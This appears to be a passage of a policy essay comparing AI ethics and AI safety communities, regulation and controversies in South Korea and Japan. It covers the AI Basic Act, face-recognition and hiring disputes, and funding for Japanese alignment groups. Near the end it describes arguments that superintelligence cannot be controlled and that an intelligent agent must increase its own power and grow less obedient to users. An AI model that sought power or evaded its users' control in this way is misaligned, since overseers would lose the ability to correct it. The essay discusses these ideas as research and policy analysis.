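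D would not yet have this protection in the EU either. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI in hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, as 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company must draw its 'AI map'").

### Why MSIT left employers out

Park attributes MSIT's reading to concern about burdening the whole economy. If every company that used AI on people were an operator, the Act would regulate most large employers, banks and hospitals, many of which already answer to other regulators. MSIT could avoid this by changing who counted as an operator, without going back to parliament. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the law was a starting point: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

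Business groups are still not reassured. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers, according to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) ("Regulating even in-house AI?"). MSIT's guidelines exempt much in-house AI. 이, a lawyer, likewise says a company doesn't become an operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI. Either the federation reads the Act more strictly than MSIT does, or its members do not want to depend on guidelines that a court could set aside.

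Park bases his reply to MSIT on environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, not just its buyers. He suspects that MSIT went wrong because its AI officials come from telecommunications. Telecoms law protects customers because telephone companies have power over them, but a software developer seldom has such power over a hospital or a large employer, which can protect itself by contract.

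MSIT's approach also spares employers by moving their duties to companies that are less able, or unable, to carry them out. A has to monitor how its software works in C's offices, though it may have no access to them. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may not even know who is using it. Resellers like B are often start-ups, yet MSIT's guidelines give them 19 of the 23 duties on the checklist for high-impact AI, largely for the benefit of larger customers. These objections are strong even for someone who cares only about business costs.

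Rights groups and Park both object that the Act does not protect D, but they propose different remedies. The rights groups want the Act to impose duties on employers and hospitals. Park would make deployers responsible for the impact assessment, perhaps starting with only public bodies, and otherwise leave the protection of people like D to the laws for each field. From 28 February 2027, a separate law will require public bodies that use AI to assess its impact, so someone applying for a job at a city hall might then have more protection than someone applying at a bank.

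### The frontier clause

Article 32 is the part of the Act that deals with AI safety in the narrow sense. A developer has to identify, assess and reduce a system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to MSIT. Under the decree, this applies only if a system meets three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the figure is a count over the whole training and not a speed.
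- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The clause draws on two international declarations. In the Bletchley Declaration, South Korea and other governments had acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, where leaders adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI*, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Bletchley had been mainly about safety. The broader wording suited a host that wanted to build an AI industry, and it acknowledged concerns about catastrophe, growth and unequal access without settling what to do when these aims conflict.

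At the same summit, sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Article 32 does not require developers to halt development or deployment, so South Korea's binding rule requires less of them than two of its largest companies had voluntarily promised seven months before the Assembly voted.

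Article 32 sets its threshold at the same number of operations as SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. California later adopted a milder transparency law, in force since January 2026. That law covers general-purpose models, whereas Article 32 can apply to any kind of AI system.

Few systems, if any, appear to fall under Article 32. Park names two American models that probably exceed its compute threshold, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they used 5 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations respectively, though Park calls such figures speculative. In January, the government believed that no model anywhere qualified. It may have doubted the estimates or thought that these models failed one of the other two conditions, which are vague enough to give MSIT plenty of discretion.

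The threshold may also be a poor guide to which systems are most capable. Park points out that models now gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering, which the threshold does not count. The Human Rights Commission's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models but would not count that computation either.

Since any developer near the threshold is foreign, MSIT also needs someone in South Korea to deal with. A foreign company without an office there must appoint a representative if its yearly revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it has a million daily users in the country. The largest American developers would have trouble avoiding this requirement.

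MSIT cut back the rules on hiring but left the frontier clause much as the Assembly had written it. Costs explain this better than the distraction argument does, since strict hiring rules would have affected thousands of Korean employers, while strict frontier rules would have affected a few foreign developers at most. The outcome appears to support the distraction argument because the duty about future disasters survived and the duty to job applicants did not, but MSIT applied the frontier rules so narrowly that safety campaigners gained little at D's expense. If anything, the two groups had the same grievance against MSIT.

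### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Its tasks are to evaluate the risks of AI, develop standards and work with similar bodies abroad.

The Korean institute's main contribution to the Act is the guideline on frontier safety, which MSIT published on the day the Act took effect. MSIT had the National Information Society Agency write the guideline on what counts as high-impact, a telecoms standards body write those on operators' duties and labelling, and a policy research institute write the one on impact assessments. Japan's institute, by contrast, covers fairness, privacy and security in a single testing guide.

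South Korea thus has separate organisations for safety in the narrow sense and for most of what campaigners call AI ethics. This looks like an ordinary division of labour rather than the first sign of a rivalry, since all of these agencies were working for one ministry on one law. The institute's guideline has had little practical effect so far because the government knew of no model to which it applied. Park also finds its obligations broad and ambiguous. Lee criticises the Act more widely for making companies document their procedures without checking whether the resulting systems are safe.

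### Item 34 and the amendments

The National AI Strategy Committee, which the Act created, also criticized the Act. In Item 34 of the final version of its action plan, published in February 2026, the committee wrote that the Act's regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It had considered postponing the Act but chose to fix it later, because a delay would have required consulting the Assembly.

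The committee told MSIT to prepare amendments that would protect affected persons instead of users and divide the duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. These changes would bring D back into the law. The committee also wanted MSIT to simplify record-keeping, reduce the burden on resellers and exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. Item 34 largely repeats Park's criticisms because he helped to shape it, so it isn't independent support for them. But it shows that a body under the president officially accepts that the Act protects the wrong people.

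MSIT set up a task force to draft the amendments, but the changes that have passed so far cover other matters. One, which took effect on 21 July, requires public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provides support for groups vulnerable to AI's effects, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) ("Half a year of the AI Basic Act"). Another requires projects that build training data with state money to share it through a public data hub, according to Newspim's October report *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) ("AI Basic Act amendment passes"). Neither requires employers to disclose anything to applicants.

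Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labelling rules"). Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Two other bills would relax or divide up the labelling duties.

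The bill closest to addressing D's problem comes from Jeon Jong-deok of the small, left-wing Progressive Party. It would extend the high-impact list beyond hiring to AI that strongly influences how employers assign and manage workers. The employer would still be a "user" unless the Assembly or MSIT also changed the definitions, and none of the bills that 안 describes would change them.

Jeon's bill on workers and Kim Sung-won's on dangerous models reached the Assembly within weeks of each other. They would amend different parts of the Act, so lawmakers could pass both. The government's reluctance to add duties is the bigger obstacle to both bills. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all AI legislation, which 김 (2026) describes in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation: amend existing laws first"). The committee wants ministries to amend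 the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' present duties rather than add to them. By then, Assembly members had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term.

The Basic Act doesn't cover defence or national security, and the committee wants a separate law for them. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is to identify ten additions to the action plan by June 2027.

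The committee also says ministries should legislate quickly if misuse of AI begins to endanger people's lives, bodies or basic rights in practice and existing laws can't deal with it. This is close to "allow first, regulate later", the principle that rights groups had kept out of the Act.

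## The AI controversies Japan and South Korea have had

In October 2021, South Korean campaigners helped to stop a government project that used travellers' faces to train surveillance software. Ten months later, Japanese illustrators forced a company to suspend an AI drawing service almost as soon as it had launched. Both countries have argued hard about AI, but in their main disputes nobody prominent seems to have complained that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from present harms, or the reverse. The disputes were mostly between people affected by AI and the companies and ministries that wanted to use it.

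### Lee Luda and the airport faces

In December 2020, the Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. Users soon posted hostile remarks it had made about lesbians and other minorities. They also learned that the company had trained it on private KakaoTalk messages that customers had uploaded to a dating-advice service. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within weeks, and the privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $90,000).

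A revised version later won acceptance. Choi reports in *Shaping AI* that Yubeen Kwon, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, explained this at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Kwon described five "loops" of correction, through technology, the market, regulators, users and ethical guidelines. In her view, ethics matters more through such practical interventions than through abstract principles. She added that developers may even have to abandon a technology if it damages the relationships around it. Her argument for stopping AI development in some circumstances is unrelated to extinction.

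According to *A Tough Balancing Act*, events that raised public awareness helped prompt Korea's guidelines and bills on AI. The Lee Luda scandal may have been one of these events, but it can't have prompted the government's own ethics standards, which came out earlier, in December 2020.

In the immigration case, the complaint was against the state. From April 2019, the Ministry of Justice and MSIT gave companies about 170 million records of people entering and leaving South Korea, to train face recognition for airports. Chang and colleagues report that twelve companies used the records, which included photographs, passport numbers, nationality, birth year and gender. About 57.6 million of the records were of Korean citizens, which is more than the country's population, so many travellers must have appeared more than once.

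The ministries wanted both to police the border and to build an industry. The agency in charge of the project valued the face images at 500 billion to 1 trillion won. It pointed out that companies would otherwise need each person's consent and have to spend 20,000 to 100,000 won per person to collect the images.

Immigration law lets officials use biometric data for entry and departure inspections, and the legal dispute was over what counts as such an inspection. Campaigners said the law allowed officials to compare travellers with their own records, but not to develop software that finds and follows one face among many. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, sided with the Ministry of Justice. It fined the ministry only 1 million won, for giving late notice that contractors were handling the data.

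The project stopped in October 2021, after press reports and questions in the National Assembly, but the people in the database got no remedy. About 20 of them asked whether the ministry had used their data. Officials refused to answer, arguing that a face alone could not identify anyone, even though the ministry was developing face recognition. The ministry then destroyed the data, and a mediation committee dismissed their case because there was nothing left to inspect.

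Campaigners took the case to the Constitutional Court in July 2022. In early 2026 the court dismissed it because the project had ended. In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, an interview published by Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights says the companies kept intellectual property from the project and promoted exports of the technology to the United States.

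The campaign stopped one project but did not change the policy behind it. In November 2023 the police finished a trial in the city of Anyang of cameras that recognise people by face and behaviour and track them. The trial project had a budget of 32.5 billion won, and the police want to extend it nationwide.

### Deepfakes, textbooks and robots

In 2024 a Korean journalist uncovered what Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea's 'world-first' AI law* (2026) calls "countless" Telegram chatrooms where people made and shared sexual deepfakes of women and girls. The victims included teachers and students. After intense public anger, the Assembly made it a crime in September to possess or watch such images, and removed the need to prove that their makers meant to distribute them. These changes went much further than the labelling rules in the AI Basic Act.

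Women's organisations worry about deepfakes but are also looking into whether AI could improve counselling for survivors of violence, Chang says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3. The Dilemma of Civil Society)* (2026). She rejects both uncritical adoption and outright refusal of AI, and regards both as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by itself and people can only accept it or turn it down.

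Far more organisations joined the fight over AI textbooks. In 2023 the Ministry of Education announced that schools would start using digital textbooks with AI tutors in March 2025, beginning with mathematics, English and information technology. The software would adapt lessons to each child and give teachers and parents a dashboard of results. The dashboard was also meant to show the child's "mood", though Chang and colleagues could not find out whether publishers would use emotion recognition to detect it.

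In August 2024, 127 organisations, including the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union and parents' groups, formed a committee against the plan. They argued that children already spent too much time on screens, that reading would suffer, and that "personalised" lessons might amount to personalised rote learning. They also objected to collecting so much data on pupils. An earlier petition to the Assembly had gathered 53,884 signatures, and the committee reportedly collected more than 100,000 within a month. The ministry still approved 76 textbooks from twelve publishers in November.

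On 26 December 2024, the day it passed the AI Basic Act, the Assembly voted to reclassify the textbooks as "educational materials" that schools could choose not to use. The acting president vetoed the change in January, but the ministry made the textbooks optional for their first year anyway. After a change of government, the Assembly passed a similar law in August 2025. Party politics helped the campaigners, because the textbooks were a project of President Yoon's government and his opponents controlled the Assembly. The campaigners based their case on education, privacy and cost, and did not need to take a view on frontier AI.

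Early in 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced that it would introduce Atlas, a humanoid robot, at its car factories, and its workers voiced concern. President Lee Jae-myung then publicly criticised their union, which made the dispute national news. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), Chang cites the dispute as an example of a wider problem. She says that the government left unions out of its discussions on AI and labour, and that many people now assume that consulting civil society slows industry down, a mindset she calls "accelerationist".

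Häggström thought the American dispute couldn't be understood without a third party, the accelerationists. In Chang's account, they are the main opponents, and AI safety campaigners don't appear.

Labour disputes also blur the line between ethics and safety. At a forum on AI and jobs at the National Assembly in May 2026, Ohseon Kwon, a law professor at Yonsei University, warned that AI can collect information around the clock and profile people's emotional states. According to Asia Business Daily's *Discussion Needed on Both AI Advancement and Protection of Citizens' Rights*, he also mentioned physical danger from malfunctioning robots. The same machine may expose a factory worker to surveillance, injury and redundancy, so a union negotiating over it has little reason to treat these as competing concerns.

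### From floppy disks to a coalition

The Korean groups that lead on privacy and AI grew out of the struggle for democracy. In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the army's Defense Security Command, revealed files on floppy disks showing that the military had been spying on civilians. This led to the first Korean lawsuit to seek damages from the state for using personal data in surveillance, even though nobody had suffered a break-in or a physical injury. In 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over their personal information.

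Activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center (Jinbonet) the same year. It provided network services for other civil society groups and campaigned on privacy. This work contributed to the recognition in 2005 of a constitutional right to control one's own data, and to the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011. By then many activists felt that separate campaigns could not keep up with increasingly technical government policy. In 2015 Jinbonet and others helped set up the Institute for Digital Rights, which does research, develops policy and teaches.

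This history probably shapes what Korean activists look for in AI. Their original example of dangerous technology is a database controlled by an unaccountable state. That example naturally leads to questions about who controls a system and who can object to it, which apply to hiring programs and frontier models alike.

The movement has widened. In January 2026, 17 organisations objected to the government's draft AI action plan, after a consultation of less than three weeks. Their press notice lists two union bodies, lawyers, women's groups, a consumers' union, a Christian media group and a centre that helps victims of online sexual violence. MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) summarises their complaint that the draft emphasised developing and using AI but did not deal adequately with its risks, companies' accountability or individual rights.

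In late March, digital rights, women's, environmental and other groups launched a permanent coalition called the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness. "Publicness" means roughly that AI should serve the public and be accountable to it. The coalition focuses mainly on the AI Basic Act, but the environmental groups also have a direct interest in data centres.

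A special law on data centres showed the coalition early on how quickly the Assembly could act. Chang says the coalition heard of the bill only after it had passed the committee stage. Members rushed to send in their opinions, but the subcommittee had already finished its review, and the full Assembly passed the bill a few days later. The science committee had not consulted the committees responsible for the environment.

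Chang makes the same complaint about the National AI Strategy Committee. She says that it has very few representatives of citizens or workers, that about 80% of its members are men, and that MSIT runs it almost entirely. She cites one result, a plan to put AI care robots in the homes of old people. The government hopes the robots will help the robotics industry and delay moves into nursing homes, which cost the state more. Chang thinks officials treated the plan as industrial policy and mostly failed to ask whether the robots would improve care.

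Groups like hers have been excluded from meetings but still won some changes to the AI Basic Act. They have no regular role when officials write the details, such as how a rejected applicant can obtain an explanation. Her account of the committee's membership would be easy to check, but her claim that consultation with other ministries is "little more than a formality" is harder to assess, because ministries that dislike a policy and lose the argument may say the same.

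She also says that research money overwhelmingly favours technology and industry over the study of social harms. In her experience, Korean academic databases contain far more studies on how privacy law hampers companies than on how to protect ordinary people, though she gives no count. If she is right, Korean ethics researchers do compete for money, which is one sign of a rivalry, but with people who promote AI rather than with safety researchers. A safety researcher who studied loss of control might well have the same difficulty getting funded.

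Chang does not claim to lead a mass movement. She thinks the beliefs that AI is vital to national growth and that regulation would spoil a technology that develops rationally by itself hold such a movement back. Most people also know AI as a chatbot that helps them and don't see the systems that judge them. Her institute has followed cases in which a job applicant gets a "level 2 rating" from hiring software and neither the applicant nor the employer knows what the rating means.

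### What "runaway AI" means in Seoul

On 6 November 2026 the coalition held a public forum called "Stop runaway AI". The title referred mostly to a political and economic runaway, though in San Francisco it would suggest a model that its makers can no longer control. The organisers wrote in Digital Justice Network's announcement of the event, *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026), that they did not want the logic of industry and policy alone to decide where AI goes. They planned two parallel discussions, on publicness and accountability.

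Two weeks earlier, in the same building, 126 people from universities, unions, civil society and industry had founded a separate body, the AI Citizens' Forum. Their declaration was mainly about inequality. They warned that a few companies and asset owners could take the gains from AI while workers and other citizens suffered the disruption. The founders saw no conflict between this concern and AI safety. ZDNet Korea's *AI시민포럼 공식 출범* (2026) ("AI Citizens' Forum officially launches") reports that they also called for standards on the safety and security of high-risk and autonomous AI, and on who is responsible for controlling it. But safety may be a minor interest, since the forum's first topics are data, citizens' rights, jobs, income and public services.

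A South Korean bill from September 2026 shows how AI ethics and AI safety could become separate areas of policy. Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and other members want people to have fair access to public AI services and the right to ask for an explanation or a review of an AI decision. According to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) ("Bill for an 'AI Basic Society Act'"), the bill is meant to supplement an existing law designed around "industry, technology and safety". This groups safety with industry and leaves rights for another law. The evidence is weak, since "safety" is probably used here in the wide official sense, but a government that gave one law to engineers and another to welfare officials would create the sort of separation that Roytburg and Miller found among researchers.

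### The robot with the broom

Japan's first well-known controversy over AI ethics was about the cover of an academic journal. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence renamed and redesigned its journal for the January 2014 issue, and the new cover showed a robot in the form of a young woman, holding a broom and with a cable attached to her back. Critics, including researchers, objected online that the society had presented housework as women's work and a woman as an appliance. Others defended the picture as harmless. The society responded with an explanation and published a discussion of the criticism in its journal.

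The argument had lasting effects. That year, Arisa Ema and other researchers formed a group to bring engineers together with people from the humanities and social sciences. Ema later sat on the council behind Japan's human-centric principles. The society also set up an ethics committee, whose members included AI researchers and a science fiction novelist. In February 2017 the society adopted ethical guidelines with nine articles, under which members should respect privacy, avoid discrimination and remove threats to human safety. Under the ninth article, an AI would also have to follow the guidelines to become a member.

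Three years after a dispute about sexism, the committee covered both discrimination and the conduct of hypothetical future machines in one short document. In the United States, different experts were already beginning to specialize in each subject. The Japanese guidelines are closer to coexistence than to bridging, because the committee didn't explain how the subjects are related. But the engineers and social scientists who might have formed two camps had at least met early, through the sexism dispute, which was not about extinction.

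### Job scores, drawings and voices

Japan's clearest profiling scandal involved Rikunabi, one of the country's main job sites for new graduates. Its operator, Recruit Career, used students' browsing records to predict how likely each was to turn down a job offer, and sold the scores to more than thirty companies. After the press revealed this in August 2019, students feared that companies had rejected them because of a bad score. Recruit said that its customers had agreed not to use the scores to select applicants, but it closed the scoring service within days.

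The privacy regulator issued its first formal recommendation against a company over the case. It later admonished the employers that had bought the scores too, whereas MSIT treats an employer under the AI Basic Act as just another customer in need of protection. In 2020 parliament tightened the privacy law, so a company must now check that a person has consented before passing on their browsing data to a recipient that will link it to their name. Japan's general AI guidelines are not binding, but the scandal over this one kind of data led to a binding rule in less than a year.

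Copyright has caused a longer fight. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let companies copy works to train AI, even for profit, unless this unreasonably harms the copyright holder. Few artists paid attention until they saw what AI could do. In August 2022, the company Radius5 launched mimic, a service that learned to imitate an illustrator from a set of drawings. Illustrators feared that strangers would upload their work, and the company suspended the service about a day after launch. It brought mimic back that autumn with checks on who had made the drawings.

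Creators then took their complaint to the government. In a 2023 survey by Arts Workers Japan, an association of people in the performing and creative arts, more than nine in ten respondents said they were worried about AI. Newspaper and magazine publishers joined the criticism that summer. The Agency for Cultural Affairs asked for comments on draft guidance about AI and copyright and received almost 25,000.

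The guidance, published in March 2024, gave the critics part of what they wanted. The agency's advisers explained that Article 30-4 does not protect a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. Anyone may still imitate an artist's general style, and the article itself did not change. In August 2025 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the American AI search company Perplexity, and *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* later sued it too.

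Japanese copyright law does not clearly protect voice actors' voices. In June 2023 the Japan Actors Union called for a right in one's voice similar to the right in one's image. In October 2024, 26 voice actors started a video campaign against the unauthorised use of their voices. A month later the union and two trade bodies asked producers not to replace actors with AI in animation and dubbing. They also wanted producers to get consent and label synthetic voices.

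The Stochastic Parrots reply to the pause letter had made much the same demands, but it was addressed to people worried about runaway AI. Japanese illustrators and actors had no such letter of their own to answer, and they addressed their demands to ministries, publishers and studios.

### Lawyers, consumers and unions in Japan

In English-language sources, Japan can appear to have hardly any civil society working on AI, partly because less of its work is translated than South Korea's. APC, the digital rights network, supported the report by Chang and colleagues and its English edition. Two German institutions, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Goethe-Institut, published Chang's views in English. Japanese unions, lawyers and creators mostly write in Japanese for Japanese officials.

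The Japan Federation of Bar Associations is the nearest equivalent to Minbyun, the Korean lawyers' group, but every practising lawyer in Japan has to belong to it. This gives it standing with the government, but it must speak for a profession with many opinions. In September 2021 it called for legal limits on face recognition by public bodies and companies, raising concerns close to those of the Korean campaigners against the airport project. The same month, the railway company JR East dropped a plan to use station cameras to detect some people released from prison, after the *Yomiuri* reported on it.

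Consumer groups have focused on remedies. During the privacy law review that began in 2023, they supported financial penalties for companies that misuse data and wanted approved consumer organisations to be able to sue on behalf of the public. Business federations resisted both proposals.

A Japanese union has also won the kind of explanation of AI use that Korean rights groups are still asking for. In 2020 a union at IBM Japan complained to the Tokyo labour relations commission that the company would not explain how it used its Watson AI in setting pay. In an August 2024 settlement, IBM agreed to disclose the factors that the system considered. The settlement covers only one company, but it gives workers there a better explanation than the AI Basic Act gives a Korean job applicant.

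Japanese civil society can fairly be called "less visible" than Korea's where a profession or workforce has a specific grievance, but "weaker" fits better on general AI law. Korean groups wrote a complete bill, opposed clauses in the government's, and built a coalition of a dozen or more organisations. Japan has no obvious counterpart. It also lacks a national human rights commission, while Korea's has repeatedly given activists' arguments an official form. Japan's AI Promotion Act gave critics less to oppose because it placed few definite duties on anyone, and a voice actor or an IBM employee had more to gain from a direct settlement than from amending it.

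South Korea's advantage is easy to exaggerate, because many of the same people and organisations are involved in several of its campaigns. Even in South Korea, the closest thing to the distraction argument in Chang's interviews is in the introduction to the third interview, where the Heinrich Böll Foundation recommends "neither technological optimism nor fear-driven panic". The foundation names no opponent, and Chang spends the interview discussing the power of large technology companies.

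## Who speaks about catastrophic risk in Japan and South Korea

Japan has at least half a dozen groups that worry about AI escaping human control, but almost none can pay anyone. In South Korea, professors and officials raise the danger, but no well-documented organisation campaigns on it. Ethics researchers in both countries have therefore had few organised opponents. In Japan, they have served on committees with their most likely opponents for years.

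### A small network in Tokyo

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who sat on the council behind Japan's 2019 principles, is probably the best-known Japanese researcher on extreme risk. In 2015 he co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes artificial general intelligence (AGI) modelled on the brain, and he now chairs it. In *Understanding AGI* (2017), an interview with him, the Future of Life Institute asked whether AGI would become "an existential threat for humanity, or an existential hope". Unlike critics of the industry, he came to the subject wanting to build AGI.

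People who shared his concern began to organise in 2023. By its own account, AI Safety Tokyo started that January with a weekly seminar on new research. Its members and guests include engineers at Google and Amazon, university researchers, a technology lawyer and a privacy consultant.

In March 2023, the London start-up Conjecture and the Tokyo neuroscience company Araya held a two-day conference on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* (2023) reports 27 participants from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. The Long-Term Future Fund, a foreign charity fund for work on extreme risks, paid for the conference. Afterwards, an online group formed with nearly 150 members, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. Conjecture was unsure whether it had started a lasting field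 or just left "a few bright students and companies chatting about alignment".

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) made the first outcome look more likely. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, studies the use of AI in science at the research institute RIKEN and Keio University. Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, co-founded it, and Yamakawa is a director. The network was running webinars and study groups by June 2024 and held a symposium to mark its founding that September. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) reported about 100 active members in its online workspace. A year later, in the talk *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"), another director, Hayashi (2025), reported more than 290 community members.

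ALIGN also announced what it called the first Japanese-language introductory course on alignment. It ran a contest for superintelligence scenarios with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, whose journal cover had started the 2014 argument about sexism. One of ALIGN's webinars drew 66 people.

In June 2024, Takahashi aimed to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within eighteen months. Evidence from 2026 suggests he missed that goal. Koskinen writes in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026) that existential risks are "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the public.

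### Eighty events and hardly any salaries

Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours collecting financial information on Japanese safety groups and their grant applications. The table gives his estimates for 2026. Some people may belong to more than one group.

| Group | People | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical research, presented at leading machine learning conferences |
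| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Seminars, conferences, governance work |
| ALIGN | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks for researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | Telling the public about existential risk |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Enough for half a full-time post | Technical training |
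| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student groups, translation, events |

These groups held about 80 events in a year. Without new funding, Koskinen expects them to employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff in 2027. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and received only small sums for hiring venues. Researchers who come to Japan from abroad often work unpaid for six months and then leave the field. The annual technical conference that AI Safety Tokyo started in 2024 moved to Oxford in 2026.

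Koskinen is asking donors for $2.1 million, so he has reasons to stress both how poor the groups are and how much they could do. He publishes his spreadsheet and invites corrections, which makes the estimates easier to trust, and the groups' reliance on volunteers also suggests that they have little money. The headcounts are less reliable, because someone counted as a researcher may work on safety only at weekends and have little political influence.

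Some of the funding Koskinen wants would come from the government. According to him, Japan's AI Safety Institute received ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, but it runs no grant programme and gives nothing to groups that focus on existential risk. He blames METI and its technology agency, which he thinks want to attract investment in more capable AI, and he never suggests that ethics research is taking the money. He is competing with industry, as is Chang Yeo-kyung on the ethics side in Seoul.

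### On the same committees

Japanese researchers encountered the distraction argument well before 2023. At an October 2017 symposium on AI and society in Tokyo, a panel on long-term problems discussed whether such problems distract from nearer ones and decided that both deserve work, according to *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (Krakovna, 2017). Viktoriya Krakovna is a safety researcher who sat on the panel, so her report is hardly neutral, and only one of the three panellists she names, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo, worked in Japan. But she also found that most participants cared more about near-term ethics, though they were still curious about the long term. An audience with those priorities could easily have taken up the distraction argument if it had wanted to.

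The government then kept bringing the two groups together. Yamakawa and the policy researcher Arisa Ema both served on the council that wrote the 2019 principles. In March 2025, the communications ministry (MIC) listed Yamakawa and Takahashi as members of its council on AI and society, with their safety organisations as their affiliations. The council's 36 members also included law professors, company executives and a representative of the housewives' federation, a consumer group. Takahashi, Ema and the same consumer representative sat on the council's smaller group on AI governance.

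By August 2026 Takahashi was no longer on the council, though MIC's later list still includes Yamakawa. The ministry had cut the council to 25 members, and the housewives' federation had also lost its seat, so Takahashi's absence does not indicate a defeat for AI safety.

People who sit on the same committees can still have different agendas. In March 2023 Ema's team at the University of Tokyo was preparing for Japan's G7 presidency. It interviewed nearly 40 experts and held a two-day workshop with about 30 researchers, officials, lawyers and company staff, as well as guests from the OECD. Ema's *AIガバナンスの課題と展望* (2023) ("Challenges and prospects for AI governance") sets out three problems: turning principles into practice, dividing work between people and machines, and fitting constantly updated software into fields such as medicine, where even small faults are unacceptable. Ema discusses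 AI in warfare but not extinction. Also in March 2023, Conjecture and Araya held their conference in Tokyo, on almost entirely different subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this compartmentalised coexistence.

Takahashi did a little more to bridge AI ethics and AI safety. He told his audience that Japan had concentrated on immediate risks such as bias and privacy, and called the lack of attention to long-term ones "a missed opportunity". But he didn't ask anyone to drop the immediate risks, and his chart of alignment research includes removing bias from today's models. Representatives of the AI Safety Institute and an industry association said at ALIGN's founding symposium that they wanted to work with the network, according to *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, an online discussion that Shoka Kadoi started in 2023.

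There appears to be no public record of a quarrel between these researchers. Membership lists don't show what people say about each other in private, and a civil committee may have avoided the subject. Still, the ethics researchers know of the Japanese safety advocates, and there have been years in which a dispute could have arisen.

### Living alongside a superintelligence

Many Japanese advocates also describe the danger differently from the signatories of the pause letter. Conjecture reports that at the 2023 conference a senior RIKEN researcher said people plainly could not control a superintelligence, but that "living alongside one seems possible". The organisers took this as a sign of optimism about technology. It is also very pessimistic about control, whereas most Western safety research rests on the hope that people can keep it.

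Hayashi gives a theoretical reason for the same worry. He argues that an ideally intelligent agent has to increase its own power to act, so developers who want AGI must make their systems more autonomous. More autonomy tends to make a system less obedient to its user.

Yamakawa and two colleagues responded by proposing a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, the study of how humanity could survive and keep its values in a world where superintelligence has the dominant influence. In June 2025 he published a manifesto that calls for people and AIs to protect "each other's well-being" and avert catastrophic risks. In January 2026 the manifesto led to a new ALIGN chapter, whose 14-member council includes a legal philosopher, a phenomenologist and a sociologist of risk, according to *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026). In American universities,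 people from these disciplines would more often be on the ethics side.

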